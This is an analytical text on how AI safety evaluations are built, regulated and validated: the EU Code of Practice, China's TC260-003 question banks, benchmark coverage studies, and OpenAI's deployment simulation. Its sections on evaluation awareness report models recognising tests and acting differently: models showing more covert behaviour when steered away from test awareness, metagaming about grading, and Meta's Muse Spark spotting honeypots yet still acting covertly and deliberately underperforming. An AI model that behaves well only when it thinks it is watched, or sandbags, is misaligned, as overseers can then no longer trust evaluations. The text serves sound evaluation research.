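Even evaluators with full access to a model cannot test whatever they like. Governments and companies write many of the lists of harms that testers use, some tests are crimes, and developers decide which results to publish. Kitchin counted regulation as an influence on what a dataset contains, and regulation affects safety suites at each of these points.

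### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies with the most advanced models must evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could affect the whole EU market. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter names four risks that every company signing it must assess:

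- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory's evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour nobody predicted. Testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the attackers the company expects. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that current evaluations meet a similar condition. Testers must also give the model the tools and scaffold it is likely to have in use. Qualified outside evaluators must run tests too, with some exceptions.

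Under the Code, each company defines its own risk levels and justifies which are acceptable. The Code does not prescribe a benchmark, a number of items or a pass mark, so two companies could follow it with suites that share no items.

The company decides which risks to assess beyond the four named ones. It must consider a long list of possibilities, including harm to public mental health, and decide which are systemic. Bad advice to heart patients might qualify if it reached thousands of them, but not if it harmed only one. The company would have to suspect such a pattern before testing for it.

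Under one exception, a company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of dangerous ability. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, the company may also skip the outside tests that could have found it. The reference model can be one that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

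Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the company can't pick only flattering examples. But if a scoring error affected 2% of items, there would be about a 90% chance that five samples missed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

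### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show compliance with the Act by following it, and other companies must show compliance in other ways. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

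The Act's duties also apply to non-signatories, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later in August, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for this.

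Until those environments are in use, regulators depend mostly on evidence that companies select. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself. It is much harder for a regulator that only reads reports to notice what a company left out than to check whether it tested what it promised to test.

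### Turning rules into test questions

The Code leaves it to companies to turn its categories into test items. AIR-Bench 2024, which supplied the refusal rates in the earlier prevalence example, shows how researchers can do this openly. Zeng and colleagues extracted 314 specific categories of risk from 16 company policies and eight sets of government rules from the EU, the United States and China, then produced 5,694 prompts covering them. Anyone can trace an item to the kind of rule behind it, and a tester can report results separately for each jurisdiction.

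A suite made this way also omits whatever the rules omit. Company policies mostly list what customers must not do, so they are a good source of items about misuse. But the suite has no category for the heart patient, who breaks no policy, or for any harm that no legislator or company lawyer had written down by 2024.

How lawyers divide a subject can also affect the score. Suppose a law lists protected characteristics as ten entries and poison as one. A suite with the same number of items for each entry would give discrimination ten times the weight of poison, even though nobody had decided that discrimination mattered ten times as much.

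China's rules go further and specify the size of the test. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in the output of generative AI services. It calls for each provider to keep three banks of questions.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Result needed in a sample |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
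| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These quotas ensure that every listed risk is tested, but a model can still pass overall after failing every question on one of them. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, failing them all lowers the model's overall score by only about 2.5 percentage points.

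The third bank is a strength because it prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Only one of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed tested for needless refusals. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and takes much the same approach. Providers still write the questions, so a company can meet every quota with easy ones.

### The same answer under two sets of rules

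Suppose a user asks the chatbot for an essay arguing that Taiwan should declare formal independence, and the chatbot writes a good one. TC260-003 lists inciting separatism and undermining national unity among its risks, so a Chinese evaluator would mark the essay as a failure and a refusal as a success.

The EU Code has no such category, and it mentions freedom of expression and information among the things a model might put at risk. An evaluator in Germany would have no reason to fail the essay. If the suite tested for needless refusals, a chatbot that declined to write it would lose a mark.

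Both evaluators scored the answer correctly, and no single answer satisfies both. Anyone who claims a chatbot is "98% safe" therefore has to say whose rules defined safety. Some of AIR-Bench's categories, such as disrupting social order, also come from Chinese rules, so a single average refusal rate gives a model credit for refusals that users elsewhere might regard as censorship.

### Tests that the law forbids

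The clearest legal bar to testing concerns sexual images of children. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess them for any purpose, so a developer may not be able to test directly whether an image model can produce them. Testers can check whether a filter blocks written requests for such images, but that does not show what the model would produce if someone got past the filter.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way round this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict safeguards. Ministers would first have to decide who may test and under what conditions.

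Companies now have more reason to want tests for whether AI systems generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. An EU ban on systems that do so took effect on 2 December 2026. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If a suite's results show no failures of this kind, the suite may not test for them.

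### Secret and hazardous knowledge

US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as classified, even if a private person works it out independently, so a company's staff usually cannot write realistic expert questions or judge whether a model's answers are right. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, whose specialists can test models against what they know. The public may learn a test's conclusion, but other researchers cannot inspect the questions or repeat the test.

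Evaluators can also use proxy tests, which cover related material that is safe to share. Samwald and colleagues include proxies for classified material among the Code's examples of evaluation methods. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It leaves out sensitive information and covers knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it.

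Failing a proxy test is more informative than passing one. A model that passes may still be unable to help build a weapon, whereas a dangerous answer in a safety test normally proves that a safety failure is possible. If the proxy questions cover knowledge that an attacker really needs, and the testers have made a serious effort to draw it out, a model that lacks it is unlikely to be much help. That inference depends on expert judgement about what attackers need, and the evidence for that judgement may be secret.

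### Private conversations and terms of service

Privacy law restricts the use of chat logs but rarely forbids it. European data-protection law treats health information as especially sensitive and normally requires a stronger justification for using it, such as the person's explicit consent. It is easier for a company to delete every conversation about illness than to ask for consent.

The same law can also help researchers, because it gives people a right to their own data. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to obtain their chat histories. The EU Code suggests privacy-preserving logging as another option for companies, which might let them count conversations of each kind without staff reading them. These counts would help with reweighting.

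Contracts can discourage tests that no law forbids. Companies' terms of service often prohibit attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which red-teaming usually involves. Researchers who do this without permission may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Some may instead test models they can download and run themselves, which would leave the most widely used products with less outside scrutiny than they warrant.

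In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for doing the research. Signatories to the EU Code now make a similar promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or for publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

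The company makes this promise in its rules for evaluators to whom it gives access, and it sets the criteria for choosing them. A student who finds a fault through an ordinary account may not be protected. The promise also does not help with the images discussed above, because a company cannot give anyone permission to commit a crime.

### What developers report about social impacts

After running a test, a developer decides whether to publish the result. Unlike the choices described so far, this decision can depend on what the test found. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on ten topics, with the same number of items in each, and the failure rate is 1% on eight topics and 10% on the other two. If the company publishes only the results for those eight, readers will see a failure rate of 1%, although the average across all ten is 2.8%.

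*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It draws on 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders.

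Annotators scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. A source got 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

The developers' figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives averages of 0.77 for academic developers and 0.56 or less for every other group. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of reports in each quarter gives about 0.56 for all 186 reports. The higher figure may include reports that developers published later.

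The comparison is also biased against developers. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper included because it measured bias was very likely to score well on bias, while a developer's release report scored 0 on every subject it left out. The gap therefore shows where readers can find detailed information, but exaggerates how much more carefully outsiders test.

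Changes over time avoid this problem because they compare developers with developers. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The mix of companies changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The average score for bias followed a less steady trend. It was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, which included only 11 models.

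Interviews with ten people at developers suggest several reasons for the gaps, though the sample is too small to show how common each one is. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Interviewees also said that good tests for some subjects do not exist, and that smaller organisations lack the staff to run evaluations.

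Outsiders cannot fill all of these gaps. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outside sources contained almost no information about them because the developers hold the records. Outsiders also focus on well-known models, especially American ones, so a less popular model may get little attention from anyone.

A score of 0 can mean either that a company never ran a test or that it ran one and kept the result private. Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail developers published, not how good their tests were. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI, which mostly cover other subjects, including biological weapons.

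### How well popular benchmarks match the EU's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU Code's list of worrying capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies use. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts.

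The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in all. A Gemini model labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. Experts had labelled a sample of 597, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
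| Tendency to hallucinate (make things up) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The hallucination label applies to an average of 61.6% of questions across the six benchmarks, ranging from 7% in BBQ to 93% in TruthfulQA. Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but it matches their detailed counts as a share of all questions. One question can have several labels, so the shares for different labels add up to more than 100%.

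Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Prandi and colleagues count them because a wrong answer to a factual question could be an invention, but they acknowledge that it could also be plain ignorance. They count 115,700 MMLU questions, although the test has only about 14,000. The higher figure is the size of the full public download, which includes 99,842 training questions from other datasets. If they used all of it, about half of all the questions in their study play no part in the MMLU scores that developers publish.

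Some labels also look wrong. The Gemini model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but a difficult academic question can only show what a model knows, not whether it would misuse that knowledge.

The zeros remain believable, because exam questions cannot test whether an agent hides its actions from a supervisor, but they largely result from the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, and the other two test bias and common falsehoods. The study excluded coding benchmarks because it considered them largely unrelated to safety, although they are relevant to both hacking and automated AI research. It also excluded SecureBio's tests of biological risk, which its own survey lists for OpenAI and Anthropic.

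Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialist tests, but argue that confidential ones do not help public accountability. That is fair, but some specialist results are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code's requirements, records details of tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Bench-2-CoP* supports the claim that a company could not use these six benchmarks alone to show compliance, but not the claim that nobody tests for loss of control.

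The study lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the final Code lists 14 and ten. The Code adds the capability to cause serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights, and it separates misalignment with human intentions from misalignment with human values. These differences would hardly affect the results.

In the final Code, the entries on the list are possible sources of risk that a company considers when identifying the systemic risks its model poses. The required evaluations then address those risks, so a company does not need a separate test for every entry. Prandi and colleagues, however, describe the entries as things that companies must evaluate.

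The study greatly overstates how well the questions cover harmful manipulation. It reports that 88% of them are relevant to this risk, because it counts questions about hallucination and bias as part of it. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, are labelled as manipulation itself. The Code describes manipulation as a deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, particularly over several exchanges, but nearly all of the questions behind the 88% ask for a single answer, and most only test whether the model knows a fact.

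## When a model can tell a test from real use

A suite can cover every relevant subject, with realistic tools and the product's own filters, and still give misleading results if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. This only requires the model to process test-like inputs differently from ordinary ones, and need not resemble human suspicion.

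The earlier formulas gave each situation one failure rate, f(x), for both testing and use. Suppose instead that a model fails at rate f_test when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate f_real when it takes it for real use. It takes a share t of the suite's items for tests, and a share s of real conversations. If the requests are otherwise alike, then

suite rate − deployment rate = (t − s) × (f_test − f_real)

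For example, a model might take 99% of a suite's items for tests but only 5% of real conversations, and fail 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 5% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate would be about 1.0% on the suite and 4.8% in deployment. Adding 10,000 items of the same kind would make the 1.0% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.8%. Reweighting the items by subject wouldn't help either, because the model would take almost none of the items in any subject for real use.

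The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The error is zero if either bracket is zero, so evidence that a model recognises tests does not by itself prove that a suite's results are wrong. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model recognising an evaluation, saying so, and behaving differently because of it. Measurements of the three often disagree.

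### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

The most direct way to check whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

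*EvalDetectBench*, which researchers at LASR Labs and AISI built, updates that study with 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

Models' apparent ability to tell tests from real use may partly be sensitivity to writing style. In one experiment, all six models rated real coding sessions as more genuine when Claude Opus 4.5 had done the work than when other models had. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and the effect persisted when the researchers replaced the last few messages with new ones.

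Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

OpenAI can compare tests with real use directly because it has the production traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports three measurements on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. For the first, separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. For the other two, monitors checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which is a test for unwanted aims or deception, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

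| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Unprompted awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests: scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Alignment tests: reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

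The classifications seem to depend mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations classified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so some of these classifications were arguably right.

The 26.80% comes mostly from a single dataset. The scheming tests combine 15 datasets. One of them, on sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. Eight of the others had a rate of zero. Weighting all 15 equally would give a rate of about 4.5%.

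None of these rates shows that GPT-5.2 behaved differently because it recognised a test. A model could correctly classify every maths competition problem as a test and still solve each one exactly as it would for a student. Williams and colleagues used a monitor to rate how much stated awareness influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in production. But the monitor was interpreting the model's reasoning, and nobody reran the tests with the awareness removed. The 1.14 is also hard to reconcile with the table. Giving the maximum rating to the 26.80% of samples counted as aware would produce an average of only 1.07, so the monitor must have found some influence in samples counted as unaware.

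The results for simulated deployment, which replays the openings of real conversations, are more useful. GPT-5.2 classified these transcripts as tests about as often as it did real ones, which makes t − s small. If its classifications reflect how it treats the conversations while working, awareness will cause little error, even if awareness strongly affects behaviour. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, which should make them easier to imitate. In a harder case, GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted unprompted awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 2.2.

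### Awareness that a model does not mention

AISI asked two Claude models after each interaction whether they had been in a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* as a warning that a fall in how often models mention being tested can hide a rise in how often they recognise tests.

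Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activations with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried this on six open-weight models. For each model, the best probe separated test prompts from real WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probes' scores correlated only weakly, below 0.19, with whether a prompt led the model to mention a test. There may have been too little variation to predict, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness and all the prompts in this comparison came from one honesty test.

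To check a probe properly, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get this information by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. Linear probes and two other methods of reading the model's activations failed to predict reliably when the sign would appear.

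However, the sign may not be a good guide to whether a model recognises safety tests. With a standing instruction that reminded it of its role, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, the exam-style knowledge test, but to only 5% on HarmBench's harmful requests, below the 14.8% for real WildChat conversations. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how models recognise exam questions.

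### Experiments on changed behaviour

The simplest way to look for changed behaviour is to compare runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026) did this for models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. But this suspicion may not have caused the difference, because scenes that look like tests may also contain more obvious hazards. In one run, the model noted that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation, but it poured the liquid because it decided that it was probably expected to.

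Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing its internal activations while it ran. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering the model away from saying it was being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it.

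These results suggest that tests can make some models look safer than they are, but the effect is not universal. Donnelly and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

### Separating recognition from format in 37 open models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied test detection and behaviour in 37 open-weight models from seven families. On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 models distinguished tests from real use better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, below the human score of 0.819. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved detection by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while model size had much less effect.

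Much of this ability came from recognising format. A problem that looks like an exam question may come from a benchmark or from a student who has pasted in homework. The researchers used 5,733 prompts that combined test-like and casual formats with both testing and real use, so that format no longer indicated the purpose. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. A different model achieved the best score on these prompts, so the two best scores are not directly comparable, but individual models also did worse. Gemma2-9B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

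This finding makes it less likely that the models have a general understanding of being tested, but it doesn't make a suite of exam-style questions reliable. If the format itself changes how a model behaves, the suite's failure rate will be wrong whether or not the model recognises a test.

To measure changes in behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical, though a hypothetical task is not necessarily a test. The model firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. It complied with almost the same share of each (11.2% and 11.4%), so the drop in firm refusals was mostly matched by a rise in ambiguous answers.

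A second experiment gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced it to 13.2%. If recognising a test were the only thing that made models more cautious, telling them that the situation was real should not have reduced compliance. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more careful.

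The averages hide large differences between models. Twenty-one of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of test awareness and its effects across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation, and it was negative (−0.79). Models that were better at detecting tests tended to change their behaviour less when the framing changed. This held after adjusting for model size, and it counts against the assumption that a model which recognises tests better will also distort their results more.

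The paper describes benchmark results as overstating safety, but its experiments do not establish that they do. Harmful requests succeeded more often when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards treating prompts as evaluations, and less often when they steered it towards treating them as deployment. The success rate shifted by up to 7.5 percentage points, in the opposite direction to the OpenAI and Apollo result.

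### Ways to reduce awareness and what they cost

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that when models detect evaluations and change their behaviour, test results can misrepresent real use, so conclusions from evaluations are not valid without mitigation. This is a serious objection to claims that a failure is rare or absent, but not to claims that one is possible.

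The paper reviews three kinds of mitigation, all with drawbacks. One is to make test environments more like deployment. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrites test prompts to look more like real requests while keeping their meaning. On 371 role-playing items, this raised a probe's average realism score by 30%, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that a model will mistake the prompt for a real request. Realistic environments can also be dangerous, as AISI found when agents with internet access targeted real people.

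Some tasks will look like tests even in a perfectly realistic environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between test awareness that comes from the environment and test awareness that comes from the task. If users bring the same tasks after release, the model will probably suspect a test then too, so the evaluation can still represent real use. In the formula, t and s are both high but differ only slightly.

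Another approach is to keep information about evaluations out of training. Developers would have to filter a large and growing literature, and even that might not be enough. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite evidence that metagaming emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning on capabilities, which rewards a model for successful work.

Evaluators can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, for instance by steering. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have, and can damage the model if it is too strong. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some settings. Even with gentler steering, evaluators are testing an altered version of the model.

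Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warns in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that attempts to reduce models' awareness of being tested may only hide it. Testers would then lose one of the few warning signs they can see without access to a model's internals.

### What alignment assessments can still establish

Evaluation awareness already limits what outside reviewers are willing to conclude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness. METR answered "Uncertain" on whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals, because honeypots, or staged temptations, are less informative when a model can recognise them. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside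 evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent honeypots but believes 989 of them are tests, about the lowest proportion in OpenAI's traditional evaluations. Only the other 11 directly test how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. With no failures in those 11, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators could justify an upper limit below 24% if they had experiments showing that believing it is being tested hardly changes this model's behaviour.

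A honeypot test is easier to interpret when the model fails it. The same blog post reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning during Apollo's tests and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed, so the tests showed that it could do both.

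## Testing whether suite results predict behaviour in deployment

A company can check whether its safety tests predict real use by recording a forecast of failures before release and counting the actual failures afterwards. Companies rarely publish both numbers, and benchmark developers seem unsure how to connect their tests to real use. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. They found a gap between the expected and actual usefulness of these benchmarks for judging deployed systems, though five interviews can't show how many other developers see the same gap.

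The most detailed published check is OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, which also supplied the awareness rates for GPT-5.2 in the previous section.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues forecast the new model's failures in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
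2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each and count the failures. If the grader finds 12 cases of harassment in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

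This method takes p(x) from real use, so nobody has to guess how common each situation is or reweight the results. It also tries to keep f(x) the same as in deployment by making the model's environment realistic. If enough people ask ChatGPT about their heart medication, some of those conversations will be in the sample, so testers don't have to think of that situation themselves.

The heart patient's conversation would still be only a partial test of GPT-5.4, because the model would write just one reply, after a month of replies from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had stayed cautious all month, the simulation could not show whether GPT-5.4 would have become less cautious over that time. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

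### Forecasts for three releases

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine mostly concern misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

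Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that earlier models had answered badly. OpenAI uses this set in its release documents. Both methods cover nine categories across three releases, for a total of 27 cases.

| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
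|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The study reports the first row as its main result. The other two rows follow from the rates in its appendix, and the last overlaps with the first two.

The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not indicate a change in either direction. Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

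The 13 cases also have a selection effect, because they are the ones where the rate changed a lot. Nobody knows which cases those are before release. A developer can only pick out cases with a large forecast change, as in the last row of the table. The simulation still did well on those, getting 10 of 12 right.

The actual rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2, whereas both methods predicted a fall.

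OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compares the forecast rates with the real ones. It measures error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1×. The median error was 1.5×, which for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. A forecaster who knew only which failures are usually common would also get a high correlation.

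### What the preregistered tests found

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered their tests, meaning that they put the forecasts and the scoring method on record in advance. If a failure occurs K times in N real replies and the forecast probability was p, the forecast receives a penalty of

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is largest when a forecast puts the probability of a failure near zero and the failure then happens often. The researchers calculated the difference in penalty between the simulation and the alternative method for each category, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of these combinations that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result.

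The two alternatives to the simulation were rates estimated from the difficult prompts and the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against difficult prompts | p-value against the previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.135 | 0.642 |
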